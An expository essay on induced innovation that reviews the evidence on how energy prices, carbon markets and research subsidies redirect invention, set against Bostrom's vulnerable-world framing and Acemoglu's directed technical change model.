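# How strongly prices and subsidies redirect research and invention

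## What would it mean for prices to steer invention?

Induced innovation is invention that happens because a change in prices or demand made it more profitable. Economists have discussed it since the 1930s, and they can now measure it in fields such as energy and medicine by comparing what inventors did before and after fuel became more expensive or a drug's market grew. Governments rely on the same idea to encourage invention when they tax carbon, subsidise research on rare diseases or promise to buy a vaccine that does not exist yet. A harder question is whether money could also move researchers away from a technology that a society feared.

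### The urn and the prospectors

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. No one can put a ball back, and if the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody will eventually pull it out. Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, started from this comparison to try to quantify the catastrophic risk from invention.

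If invention were literally like drawing balls from an urn, money could change little except the speed of drawing. Funders couldn't tell in advance which research would lead to cures and which to weapons, so they would have no reason to favour one area over another, and paying researchers to slow down would delay both.

Several critics have objected that inventors do not search at random. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, criticises Bostrom for treating technological evolution as essentially random, and proposes mapping the tree of possible technologies so that policy can direct development at its source. The online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that researchers have to specialise and do not choose which frontier to work on at random, though it doubts that regulators could reliably identify the dangerous technologies. Nielsen (2026),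 in *Which Future?*, argues that the number of possible designs grows so fast that people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them, however long they search, so the ideas and institutions that guide the search make a real difference to what they find.

Ćirković's charge is a little unfair, because Bostrom himself revises the picture when he discusses differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones so that protection arrives first. Bostrom coined the term in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen reproduces in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He wrote there that people can influence how fast technologies develop and, potentially, in what order. People dispute whether anyone can hold a dangerous technology back for long, but Bostrom argued in 2019 that order would matter even if every possible technology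 were certain to arrive. For example, a vaccine does more good if it comes two years before an engineered pathogen than two years after.

Bostrom concedes that none of this really makes sense with the original urn, so he changes it. The balls now have textures that go with their colours, so a person gets some clue before drawing one. Elastic bands join some of the balls, so drawing one drags out others. The urn becomes a long tube, since some technologies have to emerge before others are within reach. A crowd of prospectors replaces the one careful hand, all reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations."

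His practical advice depends on these changes. Texture lets a funder distinguish laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment easier, from better monitoring of disease outbreaks before either is finished. The elastic bands represent how one technology can lead to others, which is a reason for caution about speeding up DNA synthesis machines, since they are useful but would also help somebody build a weapon. The prospectors matter most for economics, because if inventors pursue rewards, somebody can try to redirect their work by changing the rewards.

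Steering invention also requires choosing which technologies to favour, and Nielsen's 2024 notes show that it can be hard to tell which ones are protective. Many analysts of the American missile shield programme of the 1980s thought that it would make a first strike more tempting, even though a shield looks defensive. Nielsen also suggests that opposition to nuclear power stopped or delayed certain nuclear technologies without banning them, by making them too expensive to develop. On that view, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on politics and public feeling. He presents the nuclear case as plausible, but not as something anyone has measured.

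### Hicks's hypothesis and elasticity

*Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) traces the economic version of the idea to John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Hicks proposed that a change in the relative prices of inputs spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". A factor is an input to production, such as labour, capital or fuel. Higher wages should therefore lead to labour-saving machines, and higher fuel prices to engines that burn less fuel.

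If a factory spends 90 on wages and 10 on fuel, an invention that cuts its labour use by a tenth saves 9, and one that cuts its fuel use by a tenth saves 1. If the price of fuel then doubles and the factory burns the same amount, its fuel bill rises to 20 and the fuel-saving invention saves 2. The labour-saving invention still saves more, but its advantage has shrunk from nine times as much to four and a half.

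In the 1960s economists wrote this down formally. In the version that Acemoglu sets out, a firm picks its mix of improvements to maximise

growth in output = (1 − s) × g_L + s × g_Z

where g_L is the rate at which new technology makes labour more productive, g_Z is the same rate for the other input, and s is the other input's share of total income. The firm cannot have as much of both as it likes. It moves along what Charles Kennedy called an innovation possibilities frontier, on which faster progress for one input costs slower progress for the other. When s goes up, the best point on the frontier shifts towards g_Z. In the factory, fuel's share of costs went from 10 percent to about 18 percent. The example assumed that the factory could not easily use less fuel, and the assumption matters. If it could have switched almost entirely to labour, fuel's share would have fallen, and in this model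 the incentive to improve fuel technology would have fallen with it.

Even then, it bothered economists that the model's firms maximise the current rate of cost reduction, an odd goal for a business, and take the quantities of inputs as given. If firms instead maximise profit by choosing their inputs and technology together, they face increasing returns, and the problem generally has no well-behaved solution. Directed technical change, which Acemoglu and others developed from the late 1990s, avoids this by having separate inventors choose the technology and earn monopoly profits on what they sell. Researchers then divide themselves between competing technologies according to profit. This also offers an answer to a question Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz posed in 1969 about which technique a researcher should improve, given that the resulting knowledge may be of little use for any other.

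Hicks's hypothesis gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Economists measure the size with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity associated with a one percent change in another. If the elasticity of fuel-saving patents with respect to the fuel price is 0.5, a 20 percent rise in the price is associated with roughly 10 percent more patents. For a firm that files 50 such patents a year, that is about five more.

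Suppressing a line of research could require a very large cut in its expected reward. If patents on a feared technology respond to that reward with an elasticity of 0.5, a government would have to cut the reward to a quarter of its old level to halve the patents, since the square root of a quarter is a half. This calculation assumes the elasticity holds for very large changes, although researchers have usually estimated it from modest ones.

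### More research, different research, earlier research

An elasticity also doesn't show what, if anything, the extra patents replaced. Imagine that inventors file 100 patents a year on electric cars and 100 on petrol engines. Fuel prices rise, and the next year they file 120 on electric cars.

If electric-car patents rise from 100 to 120 and petrol patents stay at 100, the total rises to 220. Economists would say that the rate of invention went up. The mix has changed too, with electric cars now at about 55 percent, but nobody has stopped working on petrol engines. If petrol patents fall to 80 instead, the total stays at 200 and only the direction of invention has changed. A single year's figures can't show whether the 20 extra electric-car patents describe inventions that were coming the year after anyway. If they do, next year's count drops to 80 and the price rise changed only the timing.

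These differences hardly matter to somebody who wants more electric cars soon. They matter a great deal to somebody who fears petrol engines, because only the fall from 100 to 80 shrinks the feared research. (An earlier date could still help, if the invention that comes early is a protective one.)

The history of energy technology shows how hard it can be to tell redirected invention from additional invention. In *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, Dugoua and Moscona (2025) count patents from 1990 to 2010 and find that clean technologies rose throughout, with solar and batteries rising most. Patents on combustion power, fossil fuel supply and internal combustion engines also grew, and some of these categories levelled off or declined only towards the end of the period. Dugoua and Moscona conclude that the surge in clean invention largely added to fossil research rather than replacing it.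 Trends alone can't prove this, since fossil patents might have grown even faster without competition from clean technologies. But they do show that the clean share of patents can rise while fossil invention also grows.

### Push and pull

Governments can encourage research financially in two broad ways. A push incentive, such as a grant or tax credit, lowers the cost of research. A pull incentive rewards a successful result with money or market rights, such as a prize, a guaranteed purchase or a period of exclusive sales.

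New antibiotics have attracted both push and pull incentives. Doctors try to hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to it, but this limits sales and makes the drug less profitable. Since 2012, according to Majewska, firms that develop antibiotics have been offered extra funding, which is a push, and those that succeed have been offered a longer period of market exclusivity, which is a pull. Britain has gone further with pull incentives. Under NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, the health service pays a company a fixed annual fee that depends mainly on the drug's assessed value to patients and the health system, however few doses doctors prescribe. The 2024/2025 round had a budget of £100 million a year and contracts worth £5 million to £20 million each, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new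 antibiotics to be funded with £100m*.

In practice, push and pull incentives differ in who carries the risk. A company with a grant keeps the money if the molecule fails, while a company working toward a subscription gets nothing until it has a drug. Dubois (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective*, reports broad agreement among economists that pull incentives are generally more efficient, and some evidence that they work best alongside push incentives. He also notes that pull incentives have a persistent weakness, because once the drug exists, the government has a reason to pay less than it promised, and companies know this when they decide whether to start. Dubois describes one proposal, which no country has tried, that fits neither type. Under it, a funder would repay part of the trial costs only if the drug fails.

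Both tools attract researchers. Neither has an obvious equivalent for discouraging research, because nearly everyone would qualify for a prize for not inventing something. A society that wanted less of some research would have to withdraw existing funding, tax the research, or pay more for other work and hope that the researchers switch to it.

### Counting inventions

Nobody can count ideas directly, so studies count the traces that ideas leave in records, and the choice of record can change the answer.

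Economists usually measure invention with patents. Dugoua and Moscona note that patent records are public and standardised and go back a long way, and that patent offices sort them by technology, so a researcher can find every filing on batteries. Citations between patents roughly indicate an invention's importance and the earlier work behind it. Citations and past filings also let economists estimate the knowledge stock, the earlier inventions in a field on which new ones can build. But most patented technologies never reach a market, some firms prefer secrecy, and others file defensive patents with little technical content. Results can also depend heavily on which patents are counted. Chinese inventors account for nearly 70 percent of the world's clean-energy patent families in 2020 if every family counts (a family is the group of filings that covers one invention). Their share is far smaller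 among families with filings in at least two countries, because many of them filed only in China.

Research spending reflects a firm's decisions without the wait for results, but it measures effort rather than results, and firms sometimes have a tax reason to overstate it.

For medicines, economists can also count clinical trials, which test candidate drugs in people. Trials are expensive, so a new one is good evidence that a company is seriously committed to a drug, and it appears years before any product does. A count of trials misses laboratory work that never led to human testing. It also includes many failures, since only about one candidate in eight makes it through clinical testing, and it can include trials of small changes to drugs already on sale.

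Drug approvals come closest to what patients care about, because a regulator has judged each product safe and effective. But approvals are few, and they come late. Development often takes more than a decade, so this year's approvals mostly reflect what looked profitable in the 2010s, and a study that looks for a quick response in approvals will tend to miss it. Approvals can also mislead about who invented a drug, because small firms do much of the discovery and large ones often buy them. Dubois cites US Congressional Budget Office figures showing that large companies accounted for more than half of new drug approvals from 2009, yet had initiated only about a fifth of the drugs in Phase III, the last and largest stage of testing before approval.

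Even with a good count of inventions, we can't tell from the count alone what caused it to rise. If fuel prices and fuel-saving patents go up together, the higher price may have attracted inventors, but causation can also run the other way. Successful fuel-saving inventions reduce demand for fuel and so lower its price, which hides part of the price's effect on invention. With medicines, the bias can make the effect of market size look larger than it is, because an effective drug creates sales where there were none. A large market can therefore be the result of good research as well as the reason for it. A scientific advance can also make invention easier when prices happen to be high. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, addressed this last problem by using citations in American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how useful existing knowledge was to new inventors. Energy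 prices and the quality of knowledge both had strong positive effects on invention, and leaving knowledge out distorted the estimates.

For the other problems, researchers look for changes in price or demand that the inventors did not cause. Dugoua and Moscona describe how Philippe Aghion and colleagues did this for the car industry in 2016. They gave each firm its own fuel price, an average of national prices weighted by where the firm files its patents. Suppose one carmaker files 70 percent of its patents in Germany and 30 percent in the United States, and a rival does the reverse. If fuel costs the same in both countries and then rises by 10 percent in Germany alone, the first firm's price goes up by 7 percent and the rival's by 3. Neither firm did much to cause the German increase, so a difference in what they later invent is better evidence that price matters than a worldwide trend would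 be. It is still not proof, because a government that raises fuel taxes may start funding electric-car research in the same year, and that funding would also affect the first carmaker more.

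## How strongly do energy prices redirect invention?

Energy prices have risen and fallen sharply since the early 1970s, often because of embargoes or new drilling methods that had little to do with inventors of solar panels and air conditioners. This makes energy a good test of Hicks's hypothesis. Two of the most useful estimates imply that a lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices increases patents on energy-saving and alternative energy technologies by roughly 3 to 6 percent within several years.

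### American patents after the oil embargo

The lower end of that range comes from Popp's 2002 article that used citations to measure the state of knowledge. He studied patents that Americans filed in 11 energy technologies and dated each by its application, which is close to when the research took place.

He measured each technology's share of all successful American patent applications in a year. A raw count would have been misleading because people's tendency to patent was changing for other reasons. Total applications fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to 32,000 in 1985, then rose to 59,000 by 1990. If a new law leads everybody to file 5 percent more patents, energy patents and total patents both rise by 5 percent and the share doesn't change.

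Inventors care about what fuel will cost when their product is on sale, and nobody observes that expectation directly. Popp assumed that people form it from past prices, with older prices counting for less:

expected price = P(this year) + λ × P(last year) + λ² × P(two years ago) + …

Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, gives the published estimates. The weight λ is 0.829, so last year's price counts for 83 percent as much as this year's, and the price five years ago for 39 percent. The long-run elasticity is 0.354. Since the current price carries only about 17 percent of the total weight, the elasticity in the first year is about 0.06. A lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices would therefore raise a technology's share of patents by 0.6 percent at first and by roughly 3.5 percent in the end. Half of the response arrives in just under four years, and the average lag is a little under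 five. (The 2003 paper prints those two lags with their labels swapped.)

Popp considers this response quick, and for research it probably is, but it is also fairly small. If the price of energy doubled permanently, a technology with 1 percent of American patents would end up with about 1.28 percent.

Solar invention looks far more responsive to energy prices than an elasticity of 0.354 suggests. Inventors filed 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. That elasticity can't produce a twentyfold increase unless energy becomes thousands of times more expensive, so something besides the price must have contributed. Part of the explanation is that 0.354 is an average over 11 technologies, some of them mature, while solar started from almost nothing. The Arab oil embargo began only in October 1973, so it probably doesn't explain all of that year's increase.

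In the 1999 version of the study, Popp offered another explanation. Much of the know-how for new energy sources may have existed before the crisis, and inventors took it "off the shelf" once high prices made it worth selling. Some of the early patents would then cover old ideas that inventors had decided to bring to market. Improving an established technology, such as the recovery of industrial waste heat, would have required new research and more time.

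### Why patenting fell before prices did

Patenting in most of the technologies Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. This suggests that prices were not the only influence on inventors, who would otherwise have kept filing at a high rate until energy became cheaper.

Popp's explanation is diminishing returns. The first few years of heavy research used up the easier improvements, and each further one took more work. He tested this by using citations to measure how useful older patents were to new inventors. A patent has more chances to be cited when more patents follow it, so he divided the number of citations by the number of possible ones. Suppose 100 solar patents come out in 1975 and inventors apply for 50 more in 1980. There are 5,000 possible citations between the two groups, and if 25 occur, the probability is 0.5 percent.

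After adjusting for changes in how patent offices record citations, Popp found that this probability fell over time in most of the technologies, meaning that newer energy patents were less useful to later inventors than older ones had been. But in fuel cells and in continuous casting, a method of making steel that wastes less energy and material, the usefulness of new patents peaked around 1980, so a simple downward trend can't replace the citation measure. When Popp tried using one, the estimated effect of energy prices on patents turned negative. Research had used up good ideas fastest when prices were high and more inventors were working on energy. The simple trend didn't account for this, so high prices appeared to reduce invention.

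The early peak has other possible explanations. Fading political support for energy research is one, though Popp points out that patenting dropped under President Carter, when support was at its highest. Another, harder to dismiss, is that inventors stopped expecting oil prices to keep rising before prices actually fell, a change that a formula built from past prices would miss. But this doesn't explain why later inventors found the newer patents less useful, so diminishing returns seem likely to be at least part of the cause.

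If Popp is right, a permanent tax on energy would produce a burst of patents that fades as researchers run short of good ideas and move elsewhere. The 1.28 percent figure for a doubled price may therefore be too high, because the calculation holds the quality of existing knowledge constant, and years of heavy research would lower that quality.

### Air conditioners and water heaters

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, used old Sears catalogues to study whether people ended up with more efficient appliances, which patents can't show. They collected the prices and features of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters that Sears sold between 1958 and 1993.

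For each appliance they estimated how the cost of making a model depended on its features. In a simplified form, the equation for an air conditioner is

ln(cost) = a + b₁ × ln(energy use) + b₂ × ln(cooling capacity)

If a falls, manufacturers can make the same machine more cheaply, which Newell and colleagues call overall technological change. The coefficient b₁ is negative because a model that uses less energy costs more to build. If b₁ moves towards zero, saving energy in particular has become cheaper, which they call directional change. Manufacturers can also offer more of the efficient models they already know how to build, without changing the technology.

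In 1975, cutting energy use by 10 percent added about 4 percent to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12 percent to that of a central air conditioner and 40 percent to that of a water heater. Higher energy prices reduced this added cost for the air conditioners. When electricity prices rose 10 percent, the added cost for a room air conditioner was about a tenth lower three years later, falling from 4 percent to roughly 3.6 percent. The proportional effect on central air conditioners was similar but less certain.

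Newell and colleagues found no effect of energy prices on invention in water heaters, which is surprising because gas prices rose much more than electricity prices. Relative to the prices of manufacturers' other inputs, electricity prices rose about 35 percent from their low in the early 1970s to their peak in the mid-1980s, and gas prices rose about 85 percent. Perhaps engineers had less to improve in a burner under a tank of water. The average efficiency of water heaters on sale rose by only 0.3 percent a year, compared with 1.2 percent for room air conditioners and about 2.5 percent for central ones.

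Energy prices had no clear effect on the overall rate of progress in any of the three products. In 1975, the cost of making a typical model was falling by about 2 to 5 percent a year anyway. Higher electricity prices therefore seem to have changed what air-conditioner engineers improved without speeding up their overall progress.

In a 1998 working paper, Newell and colleagues estimated that between a quarter and a half of efficiency gains over the previous two decades were associated with rising energy prices. That share is larger than the effect on invention because it includes gains from manufacturers changing which existing designs they offered. The response to prices grew after the government required appliance labels showing energy use, presumably because buyers could then see how much energy they would be paying for.

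The study's main weakness is that it infers manufacturing costs from catalogue prices by assuming that Sears kept the same profit margin on every model. If Sears accepted a lower margin on efficient air conditioners when electricity was expensive, the resulting lower prices would look like an advance in technology.

### When American gas became cheap

The oil shocks hit every American inventor at once, so their effects are hard to separate from whatever else happened in the 1970s. A later change in gas prices allowed a better comparison. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made natural gas much cheaper in North America in 2009. Other regions did not see the same fall, because for years North America lacked the capacity to export much of its gas. Gas-fired power stations compete with wind, solar and nuclear power, so cheap gas reduced the reward for inventing clean electricity technologies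 in North America.

Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, followed 110,454 people who had already patented in renewable or nuclear power. They assigned each a gas price based on where the inventor's employers filed energy patents, much as Aghion and colleagues had done for carmakers. They then compared each inventor's output across years, after removing anything that affected all inventors in the same year.

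Dugoua and Gerarden found that a 10 percent higher gas price in one year was associated with about 5 percent more clean inventions per inventor in the next, an elasticity of 0.5. The cumulative elasticity over three years was 0.55 to 0.64. They also made a stricter estimate using only the price variation that came from the North American gas boom, which rules out the possibility that progress in clean technology had lowered the price of gas. This estimate was 0.51, or 0.30 after adjusting for how long each inventor had been active. When they also split the credit for each invention among its co-inventors, it fell to 0.16, which they couldn't clearly distinguish from zero. The stricter method therefore gives less stable results, but nearly all of the estimates are clearly positive.

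Much of this evidence comes from a fall in the reward for clean invention. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 30 percent fall in the price of gas would reduce the clean output of existing inventors by about 16 percent. This is a noticeable drop, but most of their work would continue.

Dugoua and Gerarden also measured how gas prices affected the number of people entering clean energy. Over three years, the elasticity of entry with respect to gas prices was 0.62 for people who had never patented anything and 0.46 for inventors with a record in fossil fuels or in "grey" technologies, such as more efficient combustion. Entry by inventors from outside the energy field did not clearly respond.

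Dugoua and Gerarden then estimated what would happen if a carbon price of $51 per ton of carbon dioxide raised the price of gas by 54 percent for ten years. Clean patents would rise by 26 percent from the 2014 rate. Existing clean inventors would supply 71 percent of the extra patents, first-time inventors 23 percent, and inventors from fossil and grey technologies 6.5 percent. The exact total depends on applying the elasticities to an unusually large price change, but existing inventors remained the largest source in every variation they tried. They reached the same conclusion in their 2025 article.

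These results suggest that moving engineers from gas turbines to solar cells is a minor part of a carbon price's effect.

 

A higher gas price mostly leads inventors who already work on clean energy to invent more of it. On average, only 10 percent of energy inventors patent in both clean technologies and fossil or grey ones. Inventors new to clean energy normally produce about half of clean patents, but they would produce less than a third of the additional clean patents that result from a higher gas price.

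### Carbon taxes and carbon markets

A carbon price deliberately makes fossil fuels more expensive, and companies may respond to it differently than to a swing in oil prices. The largest test so far is the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005 and requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit.

The rules of the EU carbon market decide which installations need permits, so one company may be regulated while a similar one is not. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used those rules to estimate the market's effect on patenting. The market raised low-carbon invention among regulated companies by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their patents on other technologies. Companies outside the system did not change their patenting. Low-carbon patents in Europe as a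 whole rose by nearly 1 percent, which implies that the regulated companies had been filing only about a tenth of them. The overall effect was small because most low-carbon invention took place at companies the market didn't cover.

These results can't be converted into an elasticity with respect to the carbon price, because the price was zero before the market opened and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

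Companies can also respond to a carbon price by buying cleaner equipment that others have invented. In Raphael Calel's 2020 study of British firms, the carbon market encouraged invention before it encouraged much adoption. Regulated companies filed more low-carbon patents and spent more on research, but did not clearly emit less carbon per unit of output in the short run.

Swedish evidence is less favourable. Coria and Jaraite (2024), in *The Role of Environmental Policy and Public Innovation Subsidies*, examined green patents by Swedish industrial firms from 1985 to 2018. According to the summary by Tillväxtanalys, the Swedish government agency that published the report, firms in the carbon market produced fewer green patents than other firms, and those patents were narrower and less cited. Coria and Jaraite take this as a sign that the firms concentrated on complying with the rules. But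 heavy emitters may already have been less inventive in green technology, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the market's effect than Calel and Dechezleprêtre's. Coria and Jaraite also found that large innovation subsidies raised green patenting in manufacturing, while small ones did little.

Sweden has also had a carbon tax on transport fuel since a reform in 1990 and 1991, which added value-added tax to fuel as well. *Driving innovation?* (aus dem Moore, Brehm and Gruhl, 2025) estimated the effect by comparing Sweden with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose patenting tracked Sweden's before the reform. The mix approximates what Sweden would have patented without the reform. After the reform, Sweden's low-carbon transport patenting rose well above that of the mix. The increase lasted over a 15-year period, according to the Hertie School's *New paper on carbon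 tax effects co-authored by Johannes Brehm* (2025).

Ordinary fuel price changes of a similar size had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the tax had more effect because firms and drivers expected it to last. This fits Popp's model reasonably well, in which a lasting price rise eventually has almost six times its first-year effect. Still, aus dem Moore and colleagues describe the evidence for this part as suggestive. The carbon tax and the value-added tax are difficult to separate because one country introduced both in the same reform, and the lack of a significant effect from fuel prices doesn't show that they have none.

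Grubb and colleagues (2021), in *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, reviewed more than 200 papers and found that stronger demand raised patenting in industry, electricity and transport in all but a few specific cases. This held for general energy prices, carbon prices and policies that build a market for a particular technology. Counting results this way doesn't show how large the effect is, and journals may publish positive results more readily than null ones. Grubb and colleagues also note that the studies linking demand to patents don't usually show that the patents made anything cheaper or more efficient.

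### How important are the extra inventions?

Gregory Nemet had raised a related objection in a 2009 study of wind power in California. Government incentives created a market worth billions of dollars, but inventors filed fewer highly cited wind patents just as that market took off. One explanation he gave is that the industry had settled on a single turbine design, so firms could earn more by refining it than by trying something else. If the same is true of other technologies, higher energy prices may produce many small improvements and few important inventions.

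Dugoua and Gerarden's results, however, suggest that energy prices affect influential inventions at least as strongly as trivial ones. They repeated their estimates after weighting each invention by the citations it received within three years, relative to the average energy invention from the same year. If the extra patents had been mostly trivial, the weighting should have lowered the elasticity, but it rose slightly, from 0.46–0.55 to 0.53–0.64. In the stricter estimates from the gas boom, it rose from 0.30–0.51 to 0.70–0.96. They suggest that people expected cheap gas to last, which matters more for risky, ambitious research than for small improvements, so cheap gas would have discouraged the more influential clean inventions most.

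Citations only partly answer Nemet, because a modest improvement to a popular design can collect plenty of them. Patent counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, as they do for scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke of coal-fired power stations. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur. According to Popp, inventors filed more scrubber patents in those years than they did later, but they worked on making scrubbers cheaper to run, since plants gained nothing by removing more than 90 percent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced this approach with permits that companies could trade, which changed what people invented as well as how much. The later patents improved how much sulphur scrubbers removed, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 percent.

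Small inventions can also save more than they cost to develop. In an earlier study of 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp estimated that the median energy patent saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, while the industries spent about $2.25 million on research per patent. He warns that he chose industries where large savings were likely. He also estimated that about a third of the change in energy use after a price change comes from new inventions, and the rest from people adjusting how they use existing technology.

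Nemet's objection therefore seems right about some mature technologies but too pessimistic as a general rule. Patent studies can't easily answer one version of it, though, because they count inventions in categories that researchers chose in advance, such as solar power or waste heat. They can readily detect more work in a known field but are poor at detecting one that nobody had thought of.

The estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. Popp's elasticity is for a share of all American patents, while Dugoua and Gerarden's main figure is for the output of people already working on clean electricity. These people would probably react faster than the country as a whole.

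| Study | Price change | Outcome | Elasticity or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popp | American energy prices from the 1970s to the early 1990s | Share of American patents in 11 energy technologies | 0.06 in the first year, 0.35 in the long run |
| Newell and colleagues | American electricity and gas prices, 1958–1993 | Extra cost of making an appliance more efficient | No patent elasticity; for room air conditioners, 10% dearer electricity cut the extra cost by about a tenth; no clear effect for water heaters |
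| Dugoua and Gerarden | Gas prices across countries | Clean inventions per existing clean inventor | About 0.5 after one year, 0.55–0.64 over three years |
| Dugoua and Gerarden | North American gas boom from 2009 | Clean inventions per existing clean inventor | 0.30–0.51; 0.70–0.96 when weighted by citations |
| Dugoua and Gerarden | Gas prices across countries | First-time inventors entering clean energy | 0.62 over three years |
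| Calel and Dechezleprêtre | Start of the EU carbon market | Low-carbon patents by regulated companies | No elasticity; up to 10% more patents |
| aus dem Moore and colleagues | Swedish carbon tax of 1991 | Low-carbon transport patents | No elasticity; a large increase, but no significant response to similar changes in fuel prices |

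## When one line of research pays more, do its rivals shrink, and does the shift last?

The estimates so far mostly measure how much clean invention grows when fossil energy becomes more expensive, and they don't settle what happens to fossil research. That gap matters most when a society fears the research itself. A funder could double the number of people working on vaccines while others continued making viruses more dangerous. And if researchers leave a feared subject but return when the money runs out, the funder has only delayed their work.

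### Clean and dirty machines

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which clean and dirty technologies compete for the same scientists. Firms make everything from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy, and make each input with workers and machines. At the start of each period, each scientist chooses to work on either clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds improves one machine by a fixed percentage and earns a monopoly profit on it for one period. After that, others can build on the improvement, but only if they work on the same type of machine.

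Scientists choose whichever field offers the higher expected profit, so their choice depends on this ratio:

clean profit / dirty profit = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

The subscripts c and d stand for clean and dirty, and η is the chance that a scientist's work succeeds. The price of the input is p, and a higher price makes the machines that produce it more valuable. This favours the technology that is behind, since its output is scarcer. The exponent contains α, which measures how heavily production relies on machines, and Acemoglu and colleagues set it at one third. L is the number of workers in each sector, and it represents the size of the market for machines because all workers need them. A is the quality that the machines had already reached. A 10 percent improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a bad one.

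Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and research is equally likely to succeed in both fields. The quality term is one half. Clean energy is more expensive, which makes the price term about 2, so the two terms cancel out and market size determines which field is more profitable to research.

Market size depends in turn on how easily buyers can switch. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage change in the ratio of clean to dirty input that firms use when the relative price changes by one percent. This elasticity describes energy buyers and is different from the elasticity of patents. If ε is 3, the clean sector in this example employs about 0.4 workers for each one in the dirty sector. Clean research therefore pays about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty machines. By the next period, only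 the dirty machines have improved, so clean research pays even less.

This is path dependence, the tendency of research to continue where knowledge has already accumulated. If we ignore the small improvements made within the current period, the whole ratio reduces to

clean profit / dirty profit = (η_c / η_d) × (A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Scientists go to the more advanced technology when ε is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and to the less advanced one when ε is below 1 and the exponent is negative. *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* (Hémous, 2024) gives energy-saving technology as an example of the second case. Machinery can't run without energy, so when oil becomes scarce, the most profitable research is on using less of it. In such cases, research returns to a balance between the two technologies by itself, and neither can exclude the other.

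### When can the government stop paying?

In the example above, a government could move the scientists to clean research by adding a little over 150 percent to the profits from clean machines, or by taxing away a little over 60 percent of the profits from dirty ones. As clean machines improve, the necessary subsidy falls. Once they are as good as dirty ones, the government can end the subsidy, and the scientists will stay because clean research is now more profitable.

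A temporary subsidy for clean research can still last a long time. In Acemoglu and colleagues' calibration, machines improve by 2 percent a year when every scientist works on them, so clean machines that start half as good as dirty ones need about 35 years to catch up. Each year the government waits adds roughly another year of subsidy, because the dirty machines keep improving.

A temporary subsidy moves research permanently whenever ε is above 1, but dirty production stops growing only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. The second threshold is higher because better clean machines make the whole economy richer and also raise the relative price of the dirty input, which gives firms a reason to produce more of it. At an ε of 1.2, dirty production would keep growing by about 0.4 percent a year long after all research on dirty technology had stopped. At an ε of 3, it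 would eventually shrink by about 2 percent a year. An elasticity between 1 and 1.5 is therefore enough for someone worried about the research itself, but not for someone worried about the use of existing technology.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider clean technologies, such as filters, that reduce the pollution from existing machines rather than replace them. A better filter makes a dirty machine more acceptable without making it obsolete, so in this version the subsidy has to be permanent.

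They also found that a carbon tax is an inefficient way to redirect research. It discourages dirty research, but it also reduces what people can consume today. In one of their simulations, the tax had to start 40 times higher if the government could not also subsidise clean research, although the tax with the subsidy was very low.

The model shows how a shift could last, but it isn't evidence that rivals shrink, because that is built into its assumptions. The number of scientists is fixed, so each one who takes up clean research is one fewer in dirty research. But in the last section's evidence on gas prices, most of the additional clean patents came from people who already worked on clean energy, and very few came from fossil inventors. In the model, all scientists also work in the same field unless the two fields are almost equally profitable, while real carmakers work on both petrol and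 electric engines.

### How easily can clean energy replace dirty energy?

Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, used data on 26 countries from 1995 to 2009 to estimate ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. They found it was about 2 for electricity generation and close to 3 for industries outside the energy sector. Both estimates are above 1.5, which would put the world in the most favourable case, where a temporary subsidy redirects research and also stops dirty production from growing.

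Their method assumed that the elasticity was the same in every country and year, and the result for other industries doesn't hold up well without that assumption. Malikov, Sun and Kumbhakar (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimates of the Clean and Dirty Energy Substitutability*, analysed the same data with a method that let the elasticity vary. For electricity, the typical estimate was still close to 2, and it was clearly above 1 in 59 to 69 percent of observations. For other industries it was clearly above 1 in only 17 to 29 percent of them, and the typical estimate was close to zero. (Malikov and colleagues use a slightly different definition of the elasticity there, so their figures for those industries aren't directly comparable with the earlier 3.)

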